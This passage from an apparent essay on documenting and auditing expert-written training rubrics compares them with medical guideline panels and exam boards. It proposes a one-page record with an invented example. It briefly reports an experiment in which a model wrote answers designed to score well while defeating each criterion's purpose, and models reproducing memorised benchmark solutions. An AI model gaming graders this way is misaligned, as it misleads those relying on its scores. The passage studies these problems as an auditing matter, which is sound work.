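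Even an auditor with full access to the rubrics could miss the outdated dose. In Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, researchers at Amazon propose one of the more thorough audits of rubrics. They check:

- whether each criterion is well formed
- whether different judges give the same scores
- whether the scores match people's preferences
- whether a bad answer can get a high score by exploiting the wording

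None of the six methods tested for producing rubrics was best on everything. The zolpidem criterion, like the mistaken certified mail criterion, would do well on most of these checks, so an auditor would also need a pharmacist, or at least the current drug label.

### How guideline panels and examination boards do it

Other professions also write standards that strangers apply to cases the writers never see. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes medical guidelines for England, publishes the names and declared interests of its committee members and the evidence behind their recommendations. Doctors, patients' groups and companies can comment on drafts, and NICE revisits its guidelines when the evidence changes.

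Many guideline panels also use GRADE, which rates the quality of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. Readers can therefore see when a panel has made a strong recommendation on weak evidence. A criterion's weight doesn't show whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak.

Naming the authors doesn't guarantee a quick correction. In 2009 European cardiologists published a guideline that recommended beta-blockers for many patients before surgery. The chairman of the panel had led some of the main trials behind that advice. His university dismissed him in November 2011 for scientific misconduct, but the cardiologists didn't replace the guideline until August 2014. Doctors at least knew which recommendation to doubt, because the guideline cited the trials. If the advice had been a criterion in a private training rubric, outsiders couldn't have traced it to those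 trials.

Examination boards, by contrast, generally don't tell the public who wrote a question, and the board itself answers for mistakes. In 2017 the English board OCR asked pupils how Tybalt's hatred of the Capulets influences the outcome of *Romeo and Juliet*, although Tybalt is a Capulet. The regulator, Ofqual, fined OCR £175,000, and the question's author didn't have to pay. English boards publish their marking criteria after the exam. A school that thinks a pupil's grade is wrong can ask for a review, then appeal to the board, then take the case to Ofqual.

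The examination model seems a better fit for criteria authors, who have about as much control over a finished AI system as a question writer has over exam results. But it depends on a regulator that can fine the exam board. OCR's mistake was also visible to every pupil who had read the play.

Both kinds of body put far more work into each document than a developer could put into a rubric. A guideline can take a couple of years, and nobody will hold a public consultation on a rubric for one question about a tenant's lease. But some criteria apply to many prompts, and Roy and colleagues warn that a flaw in a reusable rubric can spread through a whole benchmark or training run. A developer could reasonably convene a panel for the criteria it attaches to every medical question, and rely on a short record and spot checks for the rest.

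### A one-page record for a rubric

A record for a single rubric could be shorter than the *LLJ Cards* checklist. This example, with invented details, is for a corrected version of the insomnia rubric.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Rubric and version | Insomnia question 214, version 3, March 2026 |
| Use | Training only, with a list of the models trained on it |
| Author | A-1187, internal medicine, US license, in practice until 2025 |
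| Interests | Speaking fees from a maker of sleep drugs until 2023 |
| Conditions | 40 minutes allowed, 55 used; the client set the range of weights |
| Evidence | Criterion 4 (dose): current FDA label, read March 2, 2026 |
| Reviewer | B-0342, psychiatry; changed 10 mg to 5 mg in version 2 |
| Dissent | The reviewer wanted more points for recommending therapy before any drug |
| Changes after delivery | The developer cut the weight of criterion 4 from 8 to 6 |
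| Known faults | No penalty for failing to warn about alcohol |
| Next review | March 2027, or sooner if the label changes |
| Report an error to | The developer's data quality office |

The evidence entry would probably help the most, and would help before anything went wrong, because the author has to open the drug label to fill it in and would see the new dose. When a label changes, the developer can find the criteria that rely on it and use the list of models trained on each rubric to decide which models to test.

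Known faults should be recorded because repairs are seldom complete. Roy and colleagues had one model write bad answers designed to score well on each criterion, and another model confirm that the answers defeated the criterion's purpose. These attempts succeeded 46.4% of the time with the original wording, and 36.0% of the time after the researchers added limits and exceptions. Later users of the rubric should know what those attempts looked like.

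Ten minutes of record-keeping adds about 3% to the time needed for a rubric that takes five hours to write, but it would add 56% to the 17.7 minutes that clinicians spent on each accepted rubric in the Hyperscribe study. Software can fill in the version, the time spent and the changes, so the author mainly has to fill in the evidence and interests. If the vendor doesn't pay for that time or add it to the target time, authors will have a good reason to write only "clinical experience" under evidence.

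### Who owns the criteria, and who may see them

Mercor's contractors give up their rights to what they write, so they can't publish corrections to their rubrics or keep copies to check later. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so it wouldn't stop anyone from restating the medical fact in a criterion. Much of a rubric collection's commercial value therefore depends on keeping it secret.

The vendor Scale AI sued its rival Mercor, claiming that a former executive took more than 100 confidential documents with him to Mercor, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor*. Mercor said it had never accessed the files and had no interest in Scale's trade secrets. The dispute concerned strategy for a large customer, not rubrics, but a company that sues to protect a customer strategy is unlikely to publish thousands of criteria that a competitor could train on.

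American law gives some protection to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. An outdated dose in a training rubric probably doesn't violate any law, so a physician who warned a regulator about it might not be protected.

Much of this conflict goes away if developers publish the record without the criteria. Competitors would learn that a physician checked an insomnia rubric against the label in March 2026, which would be of little use to them. Developers could also publish a cryptographic hash of each rubric, a short code that changes if anyone edits a single character. A court or auditor that later obtains the rubric could then check that it matches the version the developer had when it published the hash.

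Publishing the criteria themselves would create another problem for tests, because models may memorize them. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, all of them could reproduce some of SWE-bench Verified's solutions or problem texts from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently helped by details it remembered. OpenAI now favors tests that experts write privately. A rubric used only for training is different, since the model is supposed to learn what the rubric rewards.

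Private tests are harder for outsiders to check, however. The programmer who warned about SWE-Bench Pro could do so only because its tasks were public. Developers could copy the examination boards and publish some of their retired test rubrics each year. Outsiders would find the faults late, but they could still judge whether to trust the company's current rubrics.

Worker privacy calls for a similar compromise. Replacing experts' names with codes does little to hide who they are when only a handful of people could have written the rubric. "Criminal defense lawyer, New Hampshire, wiretapping cases" might be enough to identify someone. The public version could give only the profession and a broad range for years of experience, while the vendor keeps the list matching codes to names. Mercor's data breach is a reason to have someone other than the vendor keep that list, or at least to store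 it separately from the vendor's other data.

A record could also make it easier to blame the wrong person. The author's code appears near the top, and a company under pressure could point to it and say that a qualified physician had approved the dose. The example therefore includes the time allowed, the client's limits on the weights and the changes after delivery. Authors should be able to see and dispute these entries. Contracts should also protect them from claims over honest mistakes, because someone paid for an hour's work can't insure against the harm, while the developer can and also profits from the model.

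Fear of blame also keeps people from reporting their own mistakes. Aviation has a partial remedy. American pilots who unintentionally break a rule can report it to a confidential system run by NASA, and if they do so within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't fine them or suspend their license. A vendor could likewise promise not to drop physicians who report that a dose in their own criterion was out of date. It would have to keep a reporting channel open after the project ends and pay physicians for the time they spend reporting.
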